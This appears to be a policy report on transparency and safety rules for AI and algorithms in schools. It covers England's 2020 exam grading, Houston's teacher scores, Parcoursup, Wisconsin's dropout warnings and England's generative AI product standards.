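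The index measures what companies publish about a model in general. It doesn't cover individual marks, but what companies publish affects what schools can find out. If the developer never says what data it trained the model on, a company that builds an essay grader on it can't tell the school either.

### What schools and suppliers do

The evidence from education itself is weaker. In one of the largest audits of educational software, Human Rights Watch in 2022 examined products that governments had recommended for learning during the pandemic. It judged that 145 of 163 products (89%) handled children's data in ways that put their rights at risk or infringed them, often without children or parents knowing. The audit shows that a government's endorsement doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked what a product does. Because it was about privacy, it doesn't show how well suppliers explain marks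 or recommendations.

Surveys of schools mostly measure policies and training. The research organisation RAND found that 48% of American school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. In 2025, 45% of principals told RAND that their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. These figures show that schools are paying attention to AI, but a "policy on AI" may only be a rule about cheating. Surveys would be more useful if they recorded whether schools had ever asked suppliers for error rates and what the suppliers provided.

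On 8 September 2026, the House of Commons Education Committee heard evidence about AI guidance in England from witnesses including academics, a teachers' union official, exam boards and the exams regulator (Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026). Experts at the hearing called the Department for Education's guidance "quite laissez-faire", and MPs heard that schools wanted "much clearer rules of the road" (Jordan, *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). Two weeks later, the committee's chair said that schools "urgently need" a framework for AI (Tes, *Helen Hayes*, 2026).

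Universities have raised the same problem. The researchers Dale and Drummond warned in their *Written evidence* to the inquiry that a lack of detailed guidance could lead to fragmented and inconsistent responses.

This testimony is good evidence that schools find the guidance unclear, but it doesn't measure what they do. The complaint was also mainly about how teachers and pupils should use AI, whereas England's product safety standards are fairly specific about what suppliers should build. A school could be unsure whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework and still have a clear list of questions for the supplier.

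None of the studies above isolates the effect of a national AI strategy or of guidance for schools. This is difficult because a national document usually reaches every school at once, which leaves no comparison group. A ministry could create one by introducing a new duty in some regions a year before the others and auditing a sample of marks from both groups.

### A transparency statement that kept changing

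Australia requires its government agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, as Education Services Australia notes in its own statement. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* has followed the federal department's statement since November 2025 and had recorded three substantial revisions by October 2026. ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Education*, apparently an earlier edition of the same tracker, reproduces the text of each version up to May.

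| Subject | November 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026, according to the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for the public | The public will not interact with one when contacting the department | Not mentioned | The department operates no AI service that interacts directly with the public |
| Decisions | No fully automated outputs, and no AI alongside automated decision programs | No AI for automated decisions; staff make all decisions | No AI for final decisions, though AI supports decision-making |
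| Register of AI uses | In development | In place | In place, with its scope described |
| AI tools named | Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft Copilot | Several, including GitHub Copilot and a Databricks trial |

The statement became more informative over the year. The planned register of uses now exists, and the October version lists more tools and more uses, including administrative support for recruitment. But the department also dropped some of its promises. In 2025 it said that the public "will not" encounter a chatbot. Eleven months later it said only that it doesn't operate one, which doesn't rule out introducing one later.

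The tracker should be read with some care because an AI model writes its summaries of the changes. The April summary records a shift in public-facing AI from "none" to "with human review", but the April text doesn't mention public-facing AI. Some of the commitments listed as dropped may instead have been completed. For example, the department said in April that it was developing an AI strategy, and the October version no longer mentions this. The department may have finished the strategy or abandoned it.

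The Australian Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* supports the tracker's general account of the October rewrite. Its introduction now describes "progressively expanding" the use of AI, whereas the May version described "trialling and experimentation".

The duty to publish a statement led to regular disclosure, but it didn't hold the department to what it had disclosed. Parents who read only the current page would not know about the earlier promise. A rule requiring agencies to keep old versions online and give a reason for each commitment they remove could fix this with little effort. The statement covers the department's staff and not schools, which the states and territories run, but a school's AI policy could change in the same way without anyone noticing.

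### Why organisations don't comply

Compliance probably depends more on whether anyone checks than on penalties, judging by the two best-documented cases. New York can fine employers between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, yet few published audits. The UK register relies on government policy and a public deadline instead of fines, and departments did publish. New York's agency depended on complaints from applicants, who were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know about. In the UK, a central team knew which departments had to publish records and could follow up with them.

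A hypothetical example shows why a fine may have little effect. Suppose an employer that keeps a bad audit private has a 1% chance of being caught and fined $100,000, which is an expected cost of $1,000. If publishing the audit carries a 5% chance of a $200,000 discrimination settlement, the expected cost of publishing is $10,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the city caught more than one in ten employers that kept bad audits private. A supplier that finds its essay grader marks language learners too low would face much the same calculation.

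English schools face little risk from inspection whether or not they comply. Ofsted doesn't directly evaluate their use of AI, although inspectors can consider how it affects children. *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) covers a report recommending that Ofsted downgrade schools with weak AI strategies. This would lead more schools to write strategies but would do less for students, since a school could have an excellent strategy without ever explaining a mark to them.

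Unclear scope is the explanation with the most direct support, because 23 of the 26 New York employers who replied said that the law didn't cover them. Some were surely right, but a definition that depends on how much weight an organisation gives a score lets it describe its practice in whatever way avoids the duty. A school could likewise say that its teachers treat the software's mark as one opinion among several. Defining the duty by something an outsider can see, such as whether the software shows the teacher a mark, would fix this.

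There is less evidence on whether organisations lack the staff to comply. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began offering public bodies tailored sessions to help them list their tools and write the records, which suggests that many found this difficult. A primary school with one part-time technician would find it harder still. But a staff shortage can't be the main reason large employers and AI companies don't publish more, since they could easily afford to.

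Suppliers' secrecy limits what even a willing school could disclose. In New York, employers and their auditors usually had no access to the software's training data or inner workings. The Department for Education's two records show how control affects disclosure. The department could describe its attendance model in detail because it controlled the data and the method. For its correspondence tool, it could name GPT-4o and explain which documents the tool searches, but only OpenAI knows what went into the model. Most schools face the same limit with nearly all the AI they use, so a duty that binds only the school will mostly produce descriptions of how staff use a product, with very little about how the product works.

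## Education algorithms that were disclosed or challenged

Compliance figures cover only what organisations publish. Individual cases can also show what happened afterwards, so they test both the fourth premise, that organisations meet their duties, and the fifth, that meeting those duties makes learners safer or better able to contest decisions.

Three of the systems below did not use machine learning. England's 2020 exam grades and Houston's teacher ratings came from statistical formulas, and France's national admissions platform follows fixed rules. They are still good tests of disclosure, because nobody could blame a failure to explain them on their complexity.

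### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary instructed that students receive calculated grades instead, with a distribution similar to other years. This instruction determined what followed more than any policy on algorithms did. Ofqual, the exams regulator, described its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

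Schools submitted two things for every student in each subject: the grade the student would most likely have achieved, and the student's place in a rank order. For most classes, the model used the rank order and ignored the teacher's grade. It first predicted how many of each grade the school would get. The share of students receiving grade $k$ was roughly

$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

where $C_k$ is the share of the school's recent students who got grade $k$ in the subject. The term $q_k$ is the share one would expect this year, judging by the students' earlier exam results, and $p_k$ is the same expectation for the recent students. The proportion of this year's students with earlier results on record is $r$. The model then handed out the grades in rank order.

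Suppose 20% of a school's recent biology students got an A, when their earlier results suggested 22%. This year's students have slightly better earlier results, which suggest 25%. If every student has earlier results on record, the model predicts $20 + 25 - 22 = 23$% As. In a class of 30, that is about seven As, which go to the students ranked just below those with an A*. The next student gets a B, whatever the teacher thought of her work. At a school with an average intake and no recent A*, even an outstanding student had almost no chance of getting one.

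The model gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years, because no formula can reliably predict so few results. Teachers' grades tended to be optimistic, so this favoured small classes, which are more common at private schools. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

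About 39% of A-level grades came out lower than the teacher's, and about 2% came out higher. Ofqual emphasised in its summary that 96.4% were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. These figures are consistent because most of the reductions were by a single grade, though losing one grade can mean that a student loses a university place.

Ofqual was unusually open about this model, which it chose partly because it expected schools to find it easy to understand. It presented an outline in July and published a 319-page technical report on 13 August, the day students received their A-level results, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020).

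With the report, outsiders could work out within days why small classes had gained and why strong students at weaker schools had lost, and could see how generous the accuracy tests were. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested on 2019 data, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of students, but that measure counts a predicted B as accurate even if the true grade was an A or a C. The tests also ranked the 2019 students by their real exam results, because teachers had not ranked them at the time, so they left out any errors in teachers' rankings. Ofqual had found "no evidence" that the process introduced bias between demographic groups, but averages for large groups can look fair even when the formula treats some of their members badly, such as a top student in a school with poor past results.

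The government abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August (Ofqual, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020). Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Ofqual had already worked out that using teachers' grades alone would raise the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, making grades harder to compare with other years.

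The detailed technical report did not prevent the failure because it came out after students already had their grades. If Ofqual had published the full method in May, a school could have tested it on its own past students and found the ones it treated badly. Ministers might still not have listened, since the method did what they had asked for.

### Houston's secret scores

Teachers in Houston won their challenge to the formula used to rate them, even though the formula never became public. The ruling concerned teachers rather than pupils, but it is one of the clearest on a secret algorithm in a school system.

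From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly on "value-added" scores calculated by a private company, SAS. The score compares how much a teacher's students improved on standardised tests with the average improvement across the state. SAS's software divides the score by its standard error, and a result below −2 gives the teacher the lowest of five ratings. With a standard error of 2, a teacher whose students fell 4.02 points short of the average improvement would get −2.01 and the lowest rating, while one whose students fell 3.98 points short would get −1.99 and the next rating up. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

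The teachers' union filed public-records requests for the algorithm. The district refused, saying that the algorithm was a trade secret and that the district itself didn't have it. The union and nine teachers then sued under the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking someone's property, including a protected job, without due process.

According to the evidence in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. If a mistake was found, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, at extra cost, and other teachers' scores might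 change.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough in that case, because the controllers needed to test the samples. By the same reasoning, the district's general brochures about value-added scores were not enough for the teachers. But the judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that the proper remedy for a policy based on secret algorithms was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The EU's Court of Justice later took a different approach to credit scores, under which a company may have to show its trade secrets to an authority or a court.

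The ruling gave teachers less protection than its reputation suggests. It dealt with whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The judge treated whether the scores measured good teaching as a separate question, and the teachers lost on that question. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so a district with a poor measure but calculations that could be checked might have won the whole case. The ruling also only let the due-process claim go forward, and there was never a trial.

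The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standard. The district had already dropped SAS in 2016. Education Week (2017) reported that unions had filed more than a dozen similar lawsuits nationwide. Houston is the best-known case partly because its teachers' argument succeeded, whereas courts in Florida and Tennessee had rejected arguments that such scores were irrational.

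### France's half-open admissions platform

Since 2018, applicants to French higher education have used a national platform called Parcoursup. Each course ranks its applicants. A national algorithm then combines the rankings with quotas, such as those for students on means-tested grants, and sends out offers in order.

The 2018 law behind the platform provides for the release of the national algorithm and its source code, and the government published the code in May 2018. The law made an exception for the courses' rankings of applicants. To protect the secrecy of teachers' deliberations, a course only had to tell applicants who asked which criteria and methods it had used and the reasons for its decision. This exception matters because the national algorithm mostly applies those rankings. If a commission ranked applicants with a spreadsheet that gave 50% to maths, 30% to physics and 20% to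 French, a rejected applicant could not learn those weights from the national code.

The students' union UNEF challenged the exception, but France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, largely upheld it in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020). The judges accepted that secrecy protects the teachers' independence. They also noted that a course may not decide on an algorithm's output alone, and that rejected applicants can ask how the course weighted its criteria. But they found it disproportionate to deny everyone else this information once the admissions round was over. Each institution must therefore publish its criteria afterwards and state in a report how far it used algorithms. The court based this requirement on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account.

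Courses seem to publish their reports. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that courses release more than 11,000 a year, all available on the platform. That is better compliance than with most of the transparency rules examined so far, although the count doesn't measure the reports' quality. The government also confirmed that commissions may still withhold the algorithms themselves.

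One member's question in the Assemblée nationale cited the national audit office's complaint that the procedure lacked transparency. It also described the 2020 decision as favouring publication of local "criteria and algorithms". This overstates the decision, since the judges required publication of the criteria and the extent of any algorithm's use, but not the algorithm itself. In another reply to the Assemblée nationale, the government insisted that teachers, not an algorithm, make the offers, which is the legal position. It is harder to know how much a commission with thousands of files departs from its spreadsheet, and a report on "the extent" of algorithmic processing would not necessarily show this.

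The reports also appear after the round they describe, so they are more useful to next year's applicants choosing where to apply than to this year's applicants contesting a refusal.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used machine learning. Its method was public, but its error rates for different groups were not. According to The Markup, the state's analysts had measured a racial gap in false alarms by 2021, but pupils and parents learned of it only from The Markup's investigation in April 2023.

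The reporter, Todd Feathers, obtained this information through Wisconsin's open-records law, not through a transparency policy for AI. The correspondence is public in MuckRock's *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*. The department's lawyer redacted the files on both of the state's warning systems and then sent them. A similar request had failed in Houston, probably because Houston, like most schools today, had rented its scores from a company, whereas Wisconsin had built its own system and so had the documents.

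Once the data were available, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the predictions were more accurate for non-white pupils than for white ones. They viewed the racial gap differently from The Markup, which had worried about false alarms. Their concern was that the system might put white pupils ahead of equally at-risk non-white pupils when schools gave out extra help.

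A label can be equally reliable for two groups and still produce very different rates of false alarms. In an invented example, 70% of flagged pupils and 97% of unflagged pupils graduate on time in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high risk | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged, but graduate on time | 70 | 350 |
| All who graduate on time | 943 | 835 |
| False alarms as a share of graduates | 7% | 42% |

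The gap of about 35 percentage points arises only because more pupils in group B are at risk. It still does harm if teachers expect less of flagged pupils, because successful pupils in group B are far more likely to be flagged. Which figure a state should publish depends on what schools do with the flags, but Wisconsin never systematically collected data on how schools responded, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

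Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed scores for individual pupils at all. They argue that facts about schools and districts alone would have directed help just as well and been much easier to justify to the people affected. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, less than six months after The Markup's report. In its letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) mentioned neither errors nor race, and its only stated reason was that it wanted to explore tools that met current needs. The timing suggests that the publicity influenced the decision, but the letter doesn't prove it. In August 2026, the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still described the system's future as under evaluation.

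### A face that the software didn't find

During the pandemic, Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, had trouble getting into online exams because the monitoring software, Proctorio, didn't recognise her face. She suspected that her skin colour was the reason. The Dutch education minister Dijkgraaf (2022) told parliament that the university denied this and relied on a confidential investigation from the software company.

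She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 it found enough evidence to suspect discrimination, partly because research showed that face recognition generally works less well on darker skin. The university then had ten weeks to disprove the suspicion. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reported that the company's investigation was still not public, and that the university had not provided average login times for other students.

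In October 2023 the institute decided that the software had not discriminated against her. The university had shown that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. But the university had left her complaint for seven months, and the institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. The institute didn't blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, given the pressure of the pandemic.

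The institute can't impose fines or issue binding rulings. Equal-treatment law shifted the burden of proof, however, so this case produced an answer, whereas most produce only a dispute. Once Pocornie had given good reasons for suspicion, the university had to find out how the software worked, and she didn't have to explain it herself. VU Amsterdam then apologised and, in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), promised to review how it handles complaints and whether to continue with remote exams. The finding concerns one student's logins, so it doesn't show that the software worked equally well for everyone.

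### AI grading and AI detection in 2025 and 2026

Massachusetts was open about automated essay scoring early on. Officials discussed it with the state's Board of Elementary and Secondary Education in 2018 and again in the board's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), and the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education explains on its website that humans and computers share the scoring. In 2025, a technical fault caused the system to wrongly score about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state tests.

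A teacher in Lowell found the fault in July by reading her pupils' essays next to their scores. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that an administrator then re-marked three of them. Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven and deserved a six. The testing contractor corrected the affected scores by early August, before families would normally receive the full reports. The article also repeats the state's estimate that the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts. That estimate doesn't fit with 1,400 essays, or nearly ten per district, unless most of the corrections made no difference to a student's result.

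Humans also score 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the faulty scores. That many are easy to miss in an average across 75,000 double-marked essays, but an alert for every gap of four points or more between the two scores would probably have found some of them. The faulty scores were instead caught through a rule unrelated to AI, which has the state show districts preliminary results and give them time to report anything odd.

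In Texas, districts have used re-marks in a similar way. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% of them gained points, compared with about 43% of a smaller batch the year before. Districts presumably send the scores they find most doubtful, so these figures don't give the scoring engine's overall error rate. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that 38 Arlington schools received higher scores after re-marking in December 2025, and some rose from an F to a D. A group of districts has also sued the state over the scoring.

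Students have sued over the use of AI-text detectors. Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby of using AI to write an essay, based partly on detection software, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. He appealed within the university and lost. On 28 January 2026 a state judge called the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear his record, Newsday reported.

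Newby won without learning how the detector worked. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* reports that the judge objected because the university had not properly considered the conflicting results he submitted from other detectors. The university had also broken its own code of conduct. The rule that helped him was therefore an institutional policy, enforced through a New York procedure for reviewing arbitrary decisions. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he did not use AI, but according to the lawyers' accounts, the ruling was mainly about how the university had treated his evidence. His parents hired a lawyer because a second offence could have meant expulsion, but few students can do that over one essay.

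### What brought the information out

| Case | Open to outsiders beforehand | Who raised the problem | What led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | An outline of the method | Students, on results day | Public protest |
| Houston | General descriptions | Teachers and their union | A constitutional lawsuit |
| Parcoursup | The national code, but not the rankings | A students' union | A constitutional ruling |
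| Wisconsin | The method, but not the error rates by race | A journalist | Probably publicity |
| VU Amsterdam | The supplier's assurances | A student | An equal-treatment complaint |
| Massachusetts | The use of automated scoring | A teacher | A period for checking results |
| Adelphi | Little about the detector | The accused student | A lawsuit over unfair procedure |

No national AI strategy or set of ethical guidelines appears to have decided any of these cases. Several began before most such documents existed, so this is weak evidence against the newer ones. The effective rules were old and general: due process, access to public records, equal treatment and a university's own disciplinary code. Only France had a disclosure law written for the algorithm in question, and the lawsuit there was about the part the law had left out.

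The person who noticed the problem usually knew what the right answer should have been. The Lowell teacher had read the essays, and the English students knew what grades their teachers expected. They needed access to the result and someone who was obliged to respond. The published method became useful later, when others wanted to know the extent and cause of the fault. Wisconsin is the main exception, because no single pupil or teacher could have seen a racial gap in false alarms, and finding it required statewide figures.

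Famous failures are a biased sample, though, and the bias could make disclosure look worse than it is. Faults rarely make the news if a reviewer catches them in a draft or if nobody outside the company finds them. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose there are 100 published systems and 100 secret ones, with 20 serious faults in each group. Outsiders find 16 of the faults in the published group before anyone uses the systems, and the other four become scandals. Only two of the faults in the secret group ever become public. A list of scandals would then contain four published systems and two secret ones, and a reader might conclude that publishing is useless or even harmful, although it prevented 16 of 20 failures.

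## Whether transparency protects pupils

Even if a supplier meets every transparency requirement, pupils are safer only if somebody then acts differently. The fifth premise assumes that somebody will. In the disputes over exam grades and dropout warnings, people mostly acted after the harm had happened. Better information could also help earlier, sometimes without any pupil or parent reading it.

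### Four routes from an explanation to a safer system

Explanations could plausibly protect pupils in four ways. A teacher might use one to catch a mistake before it affects a pupil, and a pupil might use one to contest a decision. Suppliers might take more care because they know outsiders are watching, and schools might use the information to choose better products. But each depends on something the explanation can't provide.

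To catch a mistake, a teacher needs something to check the explanation against, enough time, and the authority to overrule the software. A teacher can easily check "Two of your three arguments have no evidence" by reading the essay, but not "coherence: 0.31". At three minutes each, checking the explanations for 150 essays would take seven and a half hours, which is much of the time the school hoped to save. The teacher may well skim the reasons instead, and in the experiment with tutors' praise, written reasons made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

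Catching an AI system's mistake doesn't always protect the pupil. *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes an AI security camera at a school in Baltimore County that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. By the school's account, security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't realise this and reported it. Armed police then handcuffed a pupil.

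A pupil can contest a decision only if she knows that software played a part, gets a reason specific enough to dispute, and can reach someone who must reconsider the decision in time. This is harder in schools than in most settings. The pupil is often a child, who may have to challenge a teacher she sees every day and usually needs a parent with the time and confidence to help. Appeals also correct only one result at a time. If a grader gives every language learner three marks too few and 5% of them appeal successfully, the other 95% keep the wrong mark unless someone notices the pattern.

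Scrutiny could protect even pupils who never see an explanation, because a supplier that expects an audit has a reason to test its product first. But this requires a capable auditor, and bad results must have consequences for the supplier. One school's complaint rarely has any. Scrutiny can also backfire. If a supplier must publish whatever error rates it has measured, its easiest response is to stop measuring them, so a rule needs to specify which figures the supplier has to produce.

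Schools can choose the safer product only if suppliers report comparable figures and a real alternative exists. One supplier might report that 95% of its marks fall within one grade of a human's, and another that its marks correlate at 0.85 with human marks. A head teacher can't tell from these figures which grader is better. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many American districts lack the capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Evolv of overstating what its weapons scanners could detect. Hundreds of schools used the scanners, and some could cancel their contracts only because the regulator's settlement allowed it.

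### Wrong decisions and harmful conversations

All four routes work best against wrong decisions. A mark, a placement or an accusation of cheating is a separate event that someone can examine and reverse, often before it has done much damage. A chatbot's harm mostly happens during the conversation, when the pupil reads bad advice or copies a finished answer before anyone can review it. The pupil is also poorly placed to judge the chatbot's explanation of a subject she doesn't yet understand.

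| Harm | More direct protection | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong mark | Tests on double-marked essays; a human re-mark | A specific point to dispute |
| Harmful content | Filters, and tests that try to get round them | A reason for the block, so the pupil knows whether to rephrase or ask an adult |
| A wrong answer | Accuracy tests for the subject and age group | A source or a step that the pupil can check |
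| Work done for the pupil | Hints before answers; a first attempt by the pupil | Very little |
| Emotional dependence | Time limits; alerts to staff | A reminder that the pupil is talking to software |

The clearest evidence on learning comes from an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the hinting version did about as well as that group.

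Both versions ran on GPT-4, so an account of how GPT-4 works would have been the same for both and couldn't have told a school which was safer. (The hinting version also contained teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, so the hints may not explain the whole difference.)

Evidence on emotional harm is patchier. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published research in November 2026 on children who use chatbots for more than schoolwork. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes how a homework question can turn into a conversation about a problem with a friend.

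The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 are suing OpenAI. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that the company's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without alerting anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility, and a legal complaint gives only one side. If the allegations are true, the company already had evidence that he was at risk, but no adult who could have helped him received it.

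Nobody knows how common such harms are among pupils. *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* (Menard, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll of 545 American teachers in which 54% said AI makes it harder for students to develop critical thinking, but the poll measured teachers' impressions rather than pupils' thinking. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, found that much of the recent research on AI-related teaching consists of small trials and self-reported results, with relatively little from English schools. *Let's Not Wait for Court Cases to Address Cognitive Harms in Education* (Travers-Hayward, 2026) argues that governments should regulate anyway, because with social media they waited until a generation of children had been harmed. This is a reasonable argument for simple precautions such as giving hints first, but a weaker one for keeping AI out of lessons, since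 the Turkish experiment suggests that design makes a large difference.

### England's product safety standards

England's standards, *Generative AI*, mostly rely on direct protections. The Department for Education first published them in January 2025 as "expectations". The current version, dated 19 January 2026, has 13 headings, and the table gives a typical requirement for each.

| Heading | A typical requirement | Products covered |
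|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | State whom the product is for, and support any claims with evidence | All |
| Educational use cases | Choose from eight options, such as assessment or digital assistant | All |
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images and other languages | Those pupils use |
| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and responses, and give staff reports that non-experts can understand | Those pupils use |
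| Security | Resist "jailbreaking", or attempts to get round the safeguards | All |
| Privacy and data protection | Show a privacy notice regularly, in language suited to the user's age | All |
| Intellectual property | Get permission before using pupils' or teachers' work to train models | All |
| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users, and test new versions before release | All |
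| Governance | Assess the risks and provide a formal complaints procedure | All |
| Cognitive development | Start with hints, and report how often pupils hand over their thinking | Those pupils use |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid phrases such as "I think", and set time limits | Those pupils use |
| Mental health | Detect signs of distress, such as a jump in night-time use, and direct the pupil to human help | Those pupils use |
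| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, pressure and unjustified confidence | All |

The filtering requirement has become stricter. The 2025 *Generative AI* expectations allowed suppliers to rely on a separate filter that worked on top of their product. Under the current version, suppliers should include the filter in the product so that schools don't have to find one.

Several requirements concern transparency. When a product blocks something, it should immediately tell the pupil why, in words suited to their age. Suppliers should publish their protocol for mental health crises, records of expert oversight, and a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development. The broadest requirement is that government agencies and users should be able to understand a product's "decision-making processes". An essay grader counts as an assessment product, so the student with 50 out of 100 could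 quote this line to the supplier. But the standards don't require a reason for each mark, and the line is about as vague as the national strategies.

The protective requirements are more specific about what a product should do than about how well it should do it. Filters should work "effectively and reliably", and testing should be "sufficient". Suppose 1,000 pupils at a school each send 20 messages a week, or 780,000 in a 39-week year. If one message in 1,000 should trigger the filter, that is 780 messages a year. A filter that catches 99% of them would miss about eight and one that catches 95% would miss 39, but the suppliers of both could call their filters effective and reliable.

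Alerts have the opposite problem. Suppose ten of those pupils are in serious distress in a given week, and the product flags nine of them along with 5% of everyone else. The safeguarding lead receives about 59 alerts, 50 of them false. Monitoring on this scale may also stop pupils from writing anything personal once they learn that the software reports it.

### Who has to comply, and who checks

Under the standards, the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for the whole product, even if another company built the language model inside it. Suppliers don't have to follow the standards. However, the Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) tells school staff that they should "always follow" them. Staff can't build a filter or retrain a model, so they can act on this advice only by refusing a product.

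The binding duties fall mostly on schools. SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) explains that England's statutory safeguarding guidance has required annual reviews of filtering and monitoring since 1 September 2026. The review must cover the school's use of generative AI, according to HCR Law's *Keeping children safe in the age of AI*.

Other laws bind suppliers but leave gaps. The Online Safety Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites, so a tutoring chatbot that does neither may fall outside it. In December 2026 the government opened a consultation on bringing more chatbots under duties on illegal content (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Those duties would not cover a chatbot doing a pupil's homework, which is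 legal.

For now, suppliers mostly judge their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard, and says its chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department to develop them. In *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*, Urquhart, the AI safety lead at Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials, argues that its tools do more than the standards require. Both suppliers may be right, and it is sensible for a department to consult people who build such tools. But a careless supplier could publish the same kind of table, and a school would have trouble telling it from a careful supplier's.

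Independent certification would make this easier. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* describes a more modest project, in which the university is helping the department illustrate the standards online with practical examples. These can show a school what to look for, but not whether a given product complies. The government is also trying out products in schools through its EdTech Testbeds, which will measure effects on workload, learner outcomes and inclusion, according to Baroness Smith (2026) in *Schools*. Classroom trials are better for finding out whether a product helps pupils learn than for finding rare dangers. If one conversation in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a trial with 2,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of including no such failure. Testers who try to provoke the failure will usually find it sooner.

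### The minister's statement on chatbots

On 17 November 2026, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (Tes, 2026) reported the education minister Paul Waugh's response to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm in schools. *Live blog* (Whittaker, 2026) records that education ministers took questions in the Commons the day before, so he probably gave the response there.

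The statement followed several other warnings. In October, the head of the exams regulator Ofqual called "outsourcing" pupils' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026). On 3 November, Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported that the government was worried about products that use game-like features to increase screen time, and was looking at a code of practice.

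Waugh's statement doesn't amend the guidance or ban anything, and taken literally, it conflicts with his own department's work. The department's product safety standards cover chatbots and personal tutors. It is also trialling AI tutoring, which it hopes will help disadvantaged pupils, though Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that the tutors' professional body fears a lack of human oversight. Waugh may have meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than tools built for schools. That would fit the Turkish results quite well, but a head teacher would need the department to confirm it.

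A ban on general chatbots in class would be the most direct limit, and it would not require anyone to explain a model. But it would do little about use at home, where pupils do most of their homework and teachers receive no alerts.

### Safety as a condition of purchase

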